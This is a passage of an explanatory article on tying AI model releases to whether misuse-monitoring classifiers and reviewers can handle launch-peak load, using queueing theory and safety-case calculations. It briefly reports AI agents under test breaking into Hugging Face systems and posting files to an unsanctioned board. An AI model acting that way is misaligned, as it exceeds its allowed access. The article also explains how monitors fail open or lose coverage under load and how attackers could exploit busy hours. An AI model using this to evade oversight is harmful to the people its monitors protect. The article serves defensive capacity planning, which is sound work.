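# Gating AI model releases on whether misuse monitoring can handle peak load

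## How misuse monitoring works and what limits its capacity

Misuse monitoring means detecting and acting on harmful uses of a deployed AI model, such as fraud, network attacks, or attempts to get help with a biological weapon. Classifiers, often language models themselves, do most of the checking by labeling text as permitted or prohibited. Human reviewers see a small share of the cases. The computing power, storage and staff time available on any given day limit how much a company can monitor.

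A model launch strains monitoring capacity. Before release, developers test a model for dangerous abilities and try to break its safeguards, but these tests mostly measure how well the safeguards work, not how much traffic they can handle. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once ran a public challenge against an early version of its classifiers. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of eight chemical-weapons questions, only four got answers to all eight. This is useful evidence of how hard the classifiers were to fool, but not of how they would perform on launch day, when far more requests arrive and more people probe for weaknesses. A model can therefore pass its safety evaluations even if its monitors have never handled as much traffic as the launch will bring. A capacity gate would address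 this by requiring monitoring to show enough spare capacity before a release can proceed or expand.

Capacity here means the most work a monitoring stage can complete per unit of time while meeting its quality requirement. Suppose a review team can properly judge 1,000 cases a day. If 800 arrive, its utilisation (arriving work divided by capacity) is 80%. If 900 are forecast for the busiest day, its headroom (capacity left unused at the forecast peak) is 100 cases. The team reaches saturation when 1,000 or more cases arrive every day, which means work comes in at least as fast as the team can complete it. The team could get through 2,000 cases a day by glancing at each one, but that would not raise its capacity, because the reviews would no longer meet the quality requirement.

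### While the user waits

The first check on a request is a real-time monitor, which runs while the model is answering and can block the answer. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with real-time monitors it calls Constitutional Classifiers, which are language models that examine both the user's input and the model's output. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable exchanges. At first they covered only biological weapons (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

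Anthropic still relied on biological-weapons classifiers in late 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses in the classifiers, between April and September of that year. It also reports a new automated system for finding weaknesses. For the wider range of harms, *Building safeguards for Claude* describes several classifiers running at once, each looking for a specific type of violation.

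The scarce resource at this stage is accelerator compute, meaning time on the specialised chips that run large models. A language-model classifier competes for the same kind of chip as the model it guards, and a launch raises demand for both at once. The classifier has to check every request, harmless or not, so its load rises and falls with total traffic. Anthropic described the extra compute as "moderate" after pre-production testing.

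A smaller classifier processes more requests on the same chips, but this adds monitoring capacity only if the classifier still catches the misuse it is meant to catch. The classifiers Anthropic put into production were smaller than those in its public challenge, and Anthropic conceded that the deployed system might be less robust than the challenge results imply, though it also tested the release candidates separately. A capacity figure therefore requires throughput and robustness results for the same classifier.

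When the real-time monitor falls behind, users are the first to notice, because replies slow down. The company can configure the system to fail open, which means letting a request through unchecked after a fixed wait, or to fail closed, which means refusing any request it cannot check. Failing closed also denies service to legitimate users. Failing open lowers coverage, which is the share of requests that received a completed monitoring verdict, but the service still looks healthy from the outside.

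Anthropic deliberately exempts certain vetted customers from some of the classifiers' blocks where their legitimate work requires it, and continues to monitor their compliance. For those customers, preventing misuse depends mostly on the later stages of monitoring.

### After the reply

After the answer is sent, a copy of the exchange goes to an offline monitor, which often checks it with a stronger and slower model. Anthropic explains that offline classifiers can outperform real-time ones because they do not face the same limits on latency and computation. However, they cannot intervene immediately. Anthropic uses them to find jailbreaks (prompting techniques that get around a model's safeguards), estimate how often its real-time defences fail, and measure false alarms. Late detection is still useful against the attackers who most concern the company, because they would need dozens of answers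 over weeks or months.

An offline monitor still needs chips, and a stronger model needs more of them for each request. In the summer of 2026, for example, METR, an independent evaluator, used AI to examine the logs from a July break-in by OpenAI agents under test at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and about 1.2 million file fragments on an unsanctioned message board. METR's team started with a limit of 40 million tokens a minute, had to ask OpenAI to raise it to 180 million and then 400 million, and spent roughly $400,000 in usage credits.

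A forensic inquiry involves much closer reading than routine monitoring would, so its compute use is a poor guide to what ordinary traffic would need. But compute was a bottleneck in the inquiry even though no user was waiting for a reply, and the final compute allowance was ten times the first.

The offline monitor can only check records that reach it, and log transport and storage have limited capacity. When a buffer fills up, the pipeline can hold new records back, which delays detection, or discard them, which means they never reach the monitor. Anthropic says its offline monitoring operates within retention and privacy constraints. If a company must delete an exchange after a set period and the backlog lasts longer than that, the exchange is never checked, and users don't notice the delay or the loss.

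Account-level analysis looks for patterns across many requests from the same user or organisation, because a sophisticated attack can consist of steps that look harmless one at a time. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Attackers also steal the credentials of a model's paying customers, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes such cases as difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

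This kind of analysis is limited by the amount of stored history and the compute available to search it. An overloaded system can run the analysis less often, which delays detection. It can also search a shorter stretch of history, which misses patterns that depend on older records. If an exchange is lost in transport, nobody checks the request, and later searches of the account's history won't include the exchange.

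### Reviewers and enforcement

Automated monitoring escalates the cases it cannot settle to human reviewers, whose time limits how many cases they can handle. Overload mostly delays detection, and the suspicious account stays open while its case waits. It can also leave some cases unreviewed, if a team closes old ones unread to shorten the queue. A company that needs more chips for automated monitoring may be able to reassign some from other work within hours, but a new reviewer needs training first.

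Enforcement is the block, ban or report that follows detection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says its members commonly use interventions proportional to the concern detected. Software can carry out some of these almost at once, such as disabling a tool for accounts that show signs of misuse, an option Anthropic prepared before one launch. Repairing a safeguard takes longer. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers against a new jailbreak in one to ten days, but that an attack exposing a fundamental weakness might require weeks or months of work on new defences.

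Engineers' time limits how quickly a company can fix jailbreaks. If a launch turns up several in one week, the same few people have to fix them all. When they are overloaded, misuse that the company already knows about continues.

### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Running the strongest monitor on every request would be very expensive, so companies arrange their checks as a series of filters. The Frontier Model Forum lists the usual components: content filters, general language models prompted with a description of the violation, classifiers trained for the purpose, and linear probes. A probe is a very small classifier that works on the model's internal activity, so it adds little computation.

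OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a series. Layer 0 is a set of activation probes, layer 1 a model-based reviewer, layer 2 an investigative agent and layer 3 an automated investigation, followed by human response. The system mainly targets misaligned agents, meaning AI systems that act against their operators' intentions, in OpenAI's internal traffic. The paper does not describe how OpenAI screens its customers for misuse, but the order of the layers is still relevant because it determines where a surge causes strain.

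In a hypothetical system, a first layer checks 10 million requests a day and passes 1% of them to a second layer, which passes 1% of those to reviewers. The second layer then handles 100,000 cases a day and the reviewers handle 1,000. A launch might double traffic and also double the share of requests that the first layer flags, because curious users and attackers are both testing the new model's limits. The first layer's load would then double, but the load on the later stages would quadruple, to 400,000 cases for the second layer and 4,000 for the reviewers. Measuring only the first layer, which handles the most requests and uses the least compute on each, would miss the stage most likely to saturate.

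In August 2026, when it also paused some training, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system that it said adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The system covers the riskiest internal work, so the figure doesn't apply to all customer traffic, most of which may need much lighter checks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the post behind the announcement, lists expanded monitoring of chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out as it works) and tighter security for research environments.

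An overhead percentage measures how much compute monitoring uses but not how much more is available in the busiest hour, so it can't show whether capacity is sufficient. A company that reserves a fifth of its average compute for monitoring will run short when the monitored work triples, unless the reserve grows with it.

Customer traffic matters more as models grow more capable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, designated Astra as the company's first model at its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that the model required stronger safeguards. Its November overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, has a separate heading for external deployment, where the task is to protect against misuse and misalignment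 "at scale".

### When the data stays in the customer's cloud

In the arrangement described so far, one company runs the model, stores the exchanges and reviews the suspicious ones. That is changing for some business customers, many of whom want zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no copy of prompts or responses. This protects confidential material but leaves an offline monitor nothing to analyse. Older safeguards for such customers screened requests one at a time.

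Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026, after working with more than 100 customers, and opened it as a public beta in November. The customer stores inputs and outputs in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse the stored conversations for patterns across requests, and no employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations. When the systems detect a potential threat, they create a case file without prompts or responses, which the customer's security team can retrieve from its storage or through an API. The customer then investigates internally, as *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) also describes. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

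Customers, cloud providers and Anthropic each supply part of the monitoring capacity. Pogorelec reports that customers provide and pay for the storage. The cloud provider runs the automated safeguards on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, and Anthropic runs them on its own platform. The investigators work for the customer.

Having customers review alerts complicates a capacity gate. Anthropic can test its own classifiers under heavy load before a release, but it cannot add staff to a bank's security team, and one launch may send alerts to many such teams in the same week. A full storage account or an expired access permission on the customer's side could also cut off the automated analysis, even when Anthropic has enough chips to run it. Customer review does spread the work across more reviewers, and a company's own security staff are better placed than outsiders to know whether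 an agent scanning the internal network has permission to do so. But it is also the last and slowest part of the process, so a gate would need to measure it as well as the provider's resources, for example by tracking how long cases wait before anyone opens them. Retrievals through the API might reveal part of that, but customers would have to report it for cases held in their own storage.

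## Setting the requirement: how complete and how fast monitoring must be

How long a suspicious case may wait depends on why the developer believes the model is safe to release. The developer can set out that reasoning as a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, takes its definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

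The simplest safety case is that the model cannot give dangerous help, and a monitoring backlog does not weaken that case. Once a model can give such help, the case has to rest on safeguards and so depends on monitoring capacity. A company can truthfully claim to block harmful requests only if its classifier checks every request, even in the busiest hour. Banning people who attempt misuse helps only if the ban arrives before they have what they need. Each monitoring stage therefore needs a minimum coverage and a maximum time to action.

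### Working back from a deadline

Time to action has four parts. Detection lasts from the harmful request until a monitor flags it, and queueing lasts from the flag until a reviewer opens the case. Decision is the review itself, and enforcement is the time taken to apply the block, ban or report. Their total must be shorter than the time between the first harmful request and the point where the user has enough help to cause damage.

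Suppose a safety case allows 72 hours from request to ban. If the offline monitor runs once a day, detection can take 24 hours. If decision and enforcement take two hours, 46 hours remain for queueing. A team that completes 1,000 cases a day can then have at most about 1,900 cases waiting without missing the deadline. The company can compare this capacity requirement with its launch forecast.

The deadline should apply to nearly every case, because a team could average 72 hours while a few dangerous cases waited two weeks. Queueing needs the closest attention because, once the team is at capacity, the wait can keep growing for as long as the surge lasts.

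### Misuse that takes weeks

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report focuses on people with basic scientific training who want to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic expects such a person to make dozens of queries over weeks or months. Suppose someone asks 40 questions over eight weeks, or five a week. If a monitor flags the first question and the person is banned 72 hours later, they get answers to about two more. That delay may be tolerable as long as no single answer matters very much.

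Repairing a safeguard takes longer, often one to ten days by Anthropic's estimate. Creating a new classifier took only 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but putting it into production could add days. A company that wants faster repairs may therefore gain more by speeding up deployment than by adding chips. In the eight-week example, a ten-day repair would leave the jailbreak usable for about seven questions.

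In the report, Anthropic also expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks (techniques that work on most questions in a dangerous field) would be available for at most one day in every five to ten. A footnote adds that if the output classifiers go down and the model answers harmful queries, Anthropic will treat that period as similar to, but worse than, one in which a universal jailbreak is available. A monitor that fails open under load, letting every request through unchecked, creates such a period. If this happened for six hours a day during a launch surge, the safeguard would be missing a quarter of the time, which is more than Anthropic expected from jailbreaks. An attacker could also wait for the busy hours.

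Anthropic's February 2026 risk report says that the company had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025, but that the jailbreaks it found privately took longer to fix than it had hoped. A capacity requirement should therefore use measured repair times rather than the 2025 estimate.

The weakest part of this threat model is the assumption that an attacker needs sustained help. Anthropic acknowledges that a non-expert might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without more help. It considers this less likely but has no confident view. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that sustained help probably adds more risk. But he objects that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few problems, which a single interaction could resolve. A review three days later would be too late to stop that attacker, and only real-time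 blocking would help.

### Misuse that takes hours

Automated cyberattacks leave much less time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used Claude in a series of data thefts. In one case, they went from a stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. If a reviewer opened that case after 72 hours, the attackers would already have had full control for about 69 hours. Even a one-hour review would use about a third of the time before they gained it.

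Slow review could still protect later victims. The same operators used one stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Disabling the key 72 hours after its first misuse would have prevented about 18 days of attacks with it. A company should therefore set one deadline for stopping an attack in progress and another for ending a campaign.

For attacks in progress, the safety argument has to rest mainly on real-time blocking. Anthropic designed the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, to block ransomware and malware development. They also block legitimate but high-risk defensive work, such as developing exploits. Offline monitoring is an additional layer. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks includes how much effort it takes to turn a jailbreak into a working attack and how easily an attacker can obtain it. Those two ratings could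 help engineers decide which jailbreak to fix first when several arrive in the same week.

Attackers may also need less time to get past the safeguards than the 2025 results suggest. In Anthropic's public challenge, the four people who answered all eight questions each needed at least 33 hours. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing. Anthropic reported in October that its automated system for finding weaknesses had matched or beaten the best human bug-bounty results in 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Because these tests involved different safeguards and highly capable testers, they do not show how fast an ordinary attacker would be, but they do show that a company should measure evasion time again for each release.

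### From red-team results to a risk estimate

Comparing time to action with time to harm shows whether a response would arrive in time, but not how much risk remains. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could estimate that risk. It considers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer must show that the expected harm stays below a chosen threshold.

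Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps toward causing the harm. A red team, paid for getting past the safeguards, then tries to get the requests answered. The developer records how many answers each member obtains and how long it takes. Real bans would interrupt the test, so the developer only tells members when they would have lost an account and adds the time they would have needed to get a new one. A separate red team determines that time by trying to get around the identity checks for new accounts.

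Together, these results give E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. A novice with unrestricted access who makes Q harmful requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days. If P(t) is the chance of success after t days without safeguards, and S(t) is the chance with them, then:

S(r/Q + E(r)) = P(r/Q)

The next step is an uplift model, which estimates how much risk the AI system adds. The yearly risk with safeguards is:

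R = a × D × ∫ S(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest. The added risk is R minus the risk if nobody had access to the AI system. Safeguards reduce risk in this model by making the project take longer, so some people give up before they succeed.

Slower monitoring would make E(r) smaller. Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and can use two a day, so the project takes 30 days with unrestricted access. If each account gets five answers before a ban, the novice needs 12 accounts. Each account takes three days to obtain, so bans add 36 days. If a backlog delays each ban until the twentieth answer, the novice needs only three accounts, and bans add nine days. The project then takes 39 days instead of 66, even though the classifiers and identity checks are as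 good as before.

How quickly the developer fixes jailbreaks also affects E(r). Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer updates its models against known jailbreaks every 24 hours, and that a novice cannot benefit from more than three answers a day. One jailbreak then yields about three useful answers. If updates took ten days, it could yield 30. Losing monitoring coverage is more serious than slow repair, because unchecked requests bypass the classifiers that the red team had to beat. The test results would then no longer describe the deployed system.

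The developer also needs time to respond if the safeguards suddenly fail. The example allows one month, a figure the authors call arbitrary. In their simulation, which uses example parameters and is not a forecast, risk crosses the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appears. The month includes the time it takes to notice the problem, so a backlog in offline monitoring would leave less time to fix it. The risk model also spreads attempts evenly over the year, but a launch could attract many attempts just when monitoring is slowest.

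Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they leave fast-acting threats as an open problem. Anthropic's 2025 report assessed the risk qualitatively because the company did not think it could quantify it confidently. A capacity requirement can avoid part of this difficulty. If the red-team evaluation assumed a ban by the fifth answer, monitoring must meet that limit at peak load, whatever the exact risk is.

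### When detection and bans carry the argument

Some safety cases assume that attackers will get past the model's refusals and rely on monitoring to catch them. In an example from Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, an attacker needs 100 answers to build a biological weapon, and monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each query. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

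That calculation assumes the company acts at once. If the attacker spreads the 100 queries evenly over 50 days, a 72-hour delay means that only flags on the last six queries come too late, and the chance of catching the attacker in time is still 99.2%. If the attacker finishes in four days, only flags on the first 25 queries lead to a ban in time, and the chance falls to 72%. For an attack that takes less than three days, the chance is zero.

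In the slow case, skipping checks does more damage than delaying them. If an overloaded monitor checks only half of the queries, the chance of catching each one falls to 2.5%, and the attacker's overall chance of escaping rises from 0.6% to 8%. The 72-hour delay raised it only to 0.8%. A company facing slow misuse should therefore keep a backlog of unchecked records and work through it rather than discard them.

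These figures treat each query as a separate chance to catch the attacker. In practice, someone who has found a way past the monitor once can probably do it again, so Redwood Research proposes a varied set of monitors. According to the essay, an attacker might also need only one to 30 answers if some of them were exceptionally useful. With ten queries, the chance of catching the attacker is only 40%, even without any delay.

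Detection also depends on how much time reviewers have. In the example, people can audit only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries. If traffic doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, they can audit only 0.05%, so they will miss some cases they would have caught before. Redwood Research suggests pausing users who have many queries waiting for review. An attacker then gets no more answers through that account during the wait, but innocent users who are paused lose access too.

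A monitor can also flag a case too early. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested monitors on harmful tasks split into smaller steps. Most caught 78% to 96% of the tasks, but on a scale from 0 to 1 they scored only 0.14 to 0.50 for flagging them at the right time. They lost almost all of that credit by flagging before the harmful part began, often on preparatory steps. An early flag gives reviewers more time but less evidence, so they may close the case before the harm is visible. A single model wrote every response in the benchmark, so the results may not carry over to real traffic. Still, high recall does not show that reviewers will get a case when they can act on it.

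### Requirements by layer

Anthropic's case for its biological-weapons safeguards relies mainly on real-time blocking. The company said in February 2026 that it had de-emphasised offline monitoring because the results were not actionable enough. It later launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A system like this must maintain real-time coverage at peak load, but its offline review can lag.

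Full coverage can take little extra compute. Anthropic has described a two-stage design, with a probe screening all traffic, that adds only about 1%. The coverage figure has to include every route to the model, including contractor access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering contractor chats.

Offline review cannot lag in the same way for vetted customers who are exempt from blocking. In February 2026, one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 such exemptions.

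The following table gives illustrative figures for a company that faces both slow biological misuse and fast cyberattacks. Each company would have to derive its own figures from its safety case.

| Layer | Required coverage | Longest time to action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time monitor | 100% of requests, including at peak | Before the user receives the answer | Blocking carries the safety argument |
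| Offline monitor for users with real-time blocking | 100% of exchanges, with a backlog allowed | 7 days | It finds jailbreaks that the real-time monitor missed |
| Offline monitor for users exempt from blocking | 100% of exchanges | 24 hours | Detection and bans carry the argument |
| Human review of suspected slow misuse | All escalations | 72 hours | The misuse needs dozens of answers over weeks |
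| Human review of a suspected live cyberattack | All escalations | 5 minutes to pause the account, 1 hour to decide | An attacker can take over a system within hours |
| Classifier repair | All confirmed universal jailbreaks | 10 days, with tighter access until then if the jailbreak is public | One jailbreak can help many attackers |

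## Estimating launch demand, delay and backlog

A company needs to forecast its monitoring workload to calculate how many chips and reviewers it needs to meet a coverage target and a deadline. The load on an automated monitor is the number of requests multiplied by the monitoring work each one requires. The load on reviewers is the number of requests multiplied by the escalation rate and the time per case. A launch can raise all of these factors at once, and the increases multiply.

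Suppose a model answers 100 million requests a day and its monitors escalate 48 of every million to reviewers. Reviewers then receive 4,800 cases a day, or 200 an hour. If a launch doubles the requests and raises the escalation rate to 72 per million, they receive 600 cases an hour, three times the previous number. If each case also takes 15 minutes instead of 10 because the misuse is unfamiliar, the reviewers' workload is 4.5 times what it was before the launch.

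### Why the load rises

Requests rise at launch because new users arrive and existing users try the new model. Each request also takes more work to monitor when people give the model longer tasks, because a monitor that reads whole exchanges has to process every token. An agent that works for an hour can produce far more text than a short chat, so a forecast should count tokens as well as requests.

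The escalation rate rises as people test the new model's limits. It may also rise because engineers tuned the classifiers on an older model's answers. If the new model writes differently, the classifiers may flag harmless text that they used to pass. An increase from 48 to 72 escalations per million requests means flagging only an extra 0.0024% of requests, but it gives reviewers 50% more work.

A change that small is hard to measure before the launch. A sample of 10,000 ordinary requests would produce fewer than one escalation on average at either rate, too few to reveal the difference. A sample of a million would produce about 48 escalations at the lower rate and about 72 at the higher, with a typical random error of seven to nine, so it would usually be large enough to tell the two rates apart.

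The company partly controls the escalation rate, because it sets the score at which a classifier refers a case to a person. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024), a study of content moderation on social platforms, treats filtering and staffing as one decision that balances filtering costs, classifier accuracy, hiring costs and congestion. Reviewers' decisions can also help retrain the classifier, and Lykouris (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, models a system in which congestion delays those decisions. After a launch, a badly tuned classifier could keep the load high by sending reviewers too many cases, creating a backlog that delays the labels engineers need to retune it.

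Hostile users can also raise the load on purpose, so the forecast needs a worst case as well as an expected one. The chips that run the model limit the worst case for the automated monitors, because the model cannot answer more requests than the chips can process. Escalations have no similar limit, because the classifiers could flag a much larger share of the same traffic.

### Surges at past launches

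In March 2025, OpenAI added image generation to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025), more than 130 million users created over 700 million images in the first week. That is about 100 million images a day, or nearly 1,200 a second on average, and the peak must have been higher. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT gained a million users in one hour during the surge. It took five days to gain its first million after its original launch. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week* reports that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warned of delays because of limited capacity.

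OpenAI ran short of capacity again in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. It first gave access to a handful of enterprise customers, to allow time to add computing power. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups as ‘unprecedented’ demand* that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan about a week after the launch. The plan allows 20 times as much use as the cheaper Plus plan, and OpenAI's head of product, Thibault Sottiaux, said it put the most strain on the company's systems.

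Astra also shows why counting users is not enough to estimate load. It can operate a computer, filling in forms and moving through web pages, and OpenAI warned that it could use up customers' allowances faster than the previous flagship model. The pause kept new customers out of the top plan but let existing subscribers continue. A company that responded to overloaded monitors in the same way would prevent some growth in load but would not reduce the existing load.

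Neither a larger fleet nor experience with earlier surges prevented the shortage. OpenAI had paused ChatGPT Plus sign-ups in November 2023, and by its own figures its available compute grew 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025. Sottiaux still wrote that he had "not seen anything like it". In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI suspended new subscriptions to its Kimi K3 model within days of launch. The company said the model had received "far more love than we expected" (Chan, 2026, *China’s new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity*).

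These cases show how large and unexpected a surge in demand for a model can be. They are weaker evidence about monitoring, because the figures don't include the number of suspicious requests or the time monitors took to process them. If a monitor checks every request, its traffic would grow at least as much as the model's, but the company would have to estimate the growth in escalations separately.

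### Utilisation and Little's law

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, connects a demand forecast to a delay. If λ is the average number of arrivals per unit of time, S is the average time one server needs for a job and n is the number of servers, utilisation is:

ρ = λS / n

A server can be a classifier or a human reviewer. The formula assumes that all servers work at the same rate and can take any job. When ρ is below 1, the queue can reach a steady state, in which its average length stays constant. When ρ is above 1, the queue keeps growing as long as arrivals stay at that level.

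Little's law relates the number of jobs in a system to the time they spend there:

L = λW

Little's law is L = λW, where L is the average number of jobs waiting or in progress, λ is the average arrival rate, and W is the average time from arrival to completion. If 200 cases arrive every hour and 1,000 are open on average, each case takes five hours on average. The law applies to any pattern of arrivals and any order of work, as long as the quantities are long-run averages and jobs leave as fast as they arrive.

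Engineers can use Little's law to check the average delay shown on a monitoring dashboard. If an offline monitor receives 1,000 records a second and holds an average of 3.6 million, its average delay must be one hour. If the dashboard shows ten minutes, it may be leaving out the records that are still waiting. But the law applies only to averages, so it cannot confirm that nearly every record met its deadline.

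### Example A: one classifier with a timeout

The simplest formula for delay comes from the M/M/1 queue, a model with one server. The two Ms stand for "memoryless" and describe the arrivals and the service times. Requests arrive independently at a constant average rate, which mathematicians call a Poisson process. The time each check takes follows an exponential distribution, so most checks are short and a few are long. The server takes requests in order of arrival, the queue has no size limit, nobody gives up, and the system has reached a steady state. Under these assumptions the average time from arrival to verdict is:

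S / (1 − ρ)

Suppose a classifier takes 50 milliseconds per check on average, so it can complete 20 checks a second. At 50% utilisation, the average time to a verdict is 100 milliseconds. At 80% it is 250 milliseconds, and at 90% it is 500 milliseconds, of which 450 are spent in the queue.

Now suppose the system stops waiting for a verdict after 500 milliseconds. The average alone does not show how many checks miss that limit. The M/M/1 model also gives the probability that the total time T exceeds any limit t:

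P(T > t) = exp(−t(1 − ρ) / S)

The classifier exceeds the timeout on 0.7% of requests at 50% utilisation, 13.5% at 80% and 37% at 90%. Going from 80% to 90% increases traffic by an eighth, from 16 to 18 requests a second, but nearly triples the share of late checks. The system can be set to allow or refuse the requests whose checks are late, but in both cases it acts without the classifier's verdict.

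The company can also use the formula in reverse, to find the highest utilisation that keeps late checks below a chosen limit. For this classifier, that maximum is 54% for a limit of 1% and 31% for a limit of 0.1%. With the 1% limit, a single classifier that is busy half the time is therefore close to capacity. The calculation is for a classifier that completes every check, even late ones. In practice, cancelling late checks would free the classifier sooner, but users who resend their requests would add to the load.

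### Bursts and uneven work

Launch traffic often comes in bursts, for example after an announcement, and it mixes short questions with very long tasks. Kingman's approximation, named after the mathematician John Kingman, allows for both. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use it in a study of people reviewing AI-generated work, and they name product releases as one cause of bursts. The average wait before a check begins is approximately:

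ρ / (1 − ρ) × (c_a² + c_s²) / 2 × S

Here c_a² measures how irregular the gaps between arrivals are, and c_s² measures how much the service times vary. Each is the variance divided by the square of the mean, so it equals 0 when every value is the same and 1 in the M/M/1 model. The approximation applies to one server in a steady state, with independent gaps and independent service times. It becomes exact as utilisation approaches 100%, and Bartolucci and Vivo describe it as reasonably accurate at moderate utilisation.

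At 80% utilisation, requests to the 50-millisecond classifier wait an average of 200 milliseconds if both measures equal 1. If bursts raise c_a² to 5, the average wait rises to 600 milliseconds, which is longer than the timeout, even though the day's average traffic has not changed.

Variation in check times has a similar effect. Suppose nine in ten checks take 20 milliseconds and one in ten, on a long agent transcript, takes 320. The average is still 50 milliseconds, but c_s² is 3.24. With Poisson arrivals at 80% utilisation, the average wait rises from 200 milliseconds to 424. A company that measured only the average check time would miss this increase.

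For a capacity gate, an upper limit on the wait can be more useful than an approximation. *Simple and explicit bounds for multi-server queues with 1/(1−ρ) scaling* (2017) discusses such a limit, which Kingman published in 1962:

average wait ≤ (σ_A² + σ_S²) / (2G(1 − ρ))

Here σ_A² is the variance of the gaps between arrivals, σ_S² is the variance of the service times, and G is the average gap. In the example with bursts, the bound is about 880 milliseconds, compared with 600 for the approximation. The bound also requires one server and a steady state, so it does not apply when traffic exceeds capacity.

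### Why a pooled fleet fails abruptly

A large service would run many classifiers with one shared queue, sending each request to whichever classifier is free. With separate queues, one classifier could sit idle while requests waited for another. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) compares the two arrangements and shows that sharing can greatly reduce delay at the same utilisation.

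The Erlang C formula gives the probability that an arriving job has to wait for one of n servers. It uses the offered load A = λS, which is the average number of servers the work would keep busy:

C = (Aⁿ / n!) / ((1 − ρ) × Σ (Aᵏ / k!) + Aⁿ / n!)

The sum runs from k = 0 to n − 1, and ρ is A/n. The average wait is C × S / (n − A). The assumptions are the same as for the M/M/1 queue, except that n identical servers share a single queue.

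The following table compares one classifier with a pool of 100. Each classifier takes 50 milliseconds per check on average. "Late" means the verdict takes more than 500 milliseconds.

| Utilisation | One classifier: average time | One classifier: late | Pool of 100: average time | Pool of 100: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 ms | 0.7% | 50 ms | under 0.01% |
| 80% | 250 ms | 13.5% | 50 ms | under 0.01% |
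| 90% | 500 ms | 37% | 51 ms | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 5 seconds | 90% | 94 ms | 0.04% |
| 99.9% | 50 seconds | 99% | 544 ms | 40% |

Utilisation gives the company an earlier warning of overload than delay does. At 90% utilisation the pool is still almost as fast as an empty system, so a latency chart gives almost no warning. The pool can complete 2,000 checks a second. If 2,020 arrive each second, 1% more than it can handle, the queue grows by 20 checks a second and most checks are late within about a minute. If traffic doubles, most are late within about half a second.

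These figures also hold only if all the classifiers share one queue. If the company splits them by region or model version, each group has its own queue and saturation point, so one group can be overloaded while the fleet as a whole has plenty of spare capacity.

The square-root staffing rule gives a quick estimate of how many servers a pool needs:

n = A + β√A

A higher β means fewer jobs have to wait. The square root appears because random variation in a Poisson process grows with the square root of its average, so a larger pool needs proportionally less spare capacity. The rule shares Erlang C's assumptions and works best for large pools.

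The rule protects against random variation around a known average, but a launch forecast of that average can be wrong. *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* (2013) extends the Erlang C model to this problem. Suppose a company expects enough work to keep 10,000 classifiers busy and chooses a β of 1.15. The rule adds only 115 spare classifiers, so traffic 2% above the forecast would saturate the fleet. The company needs separate headroom for forecast error, which at a launch may have to be far larger than the spare capacity the rule provides.

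### Example B: reviewers before the launch

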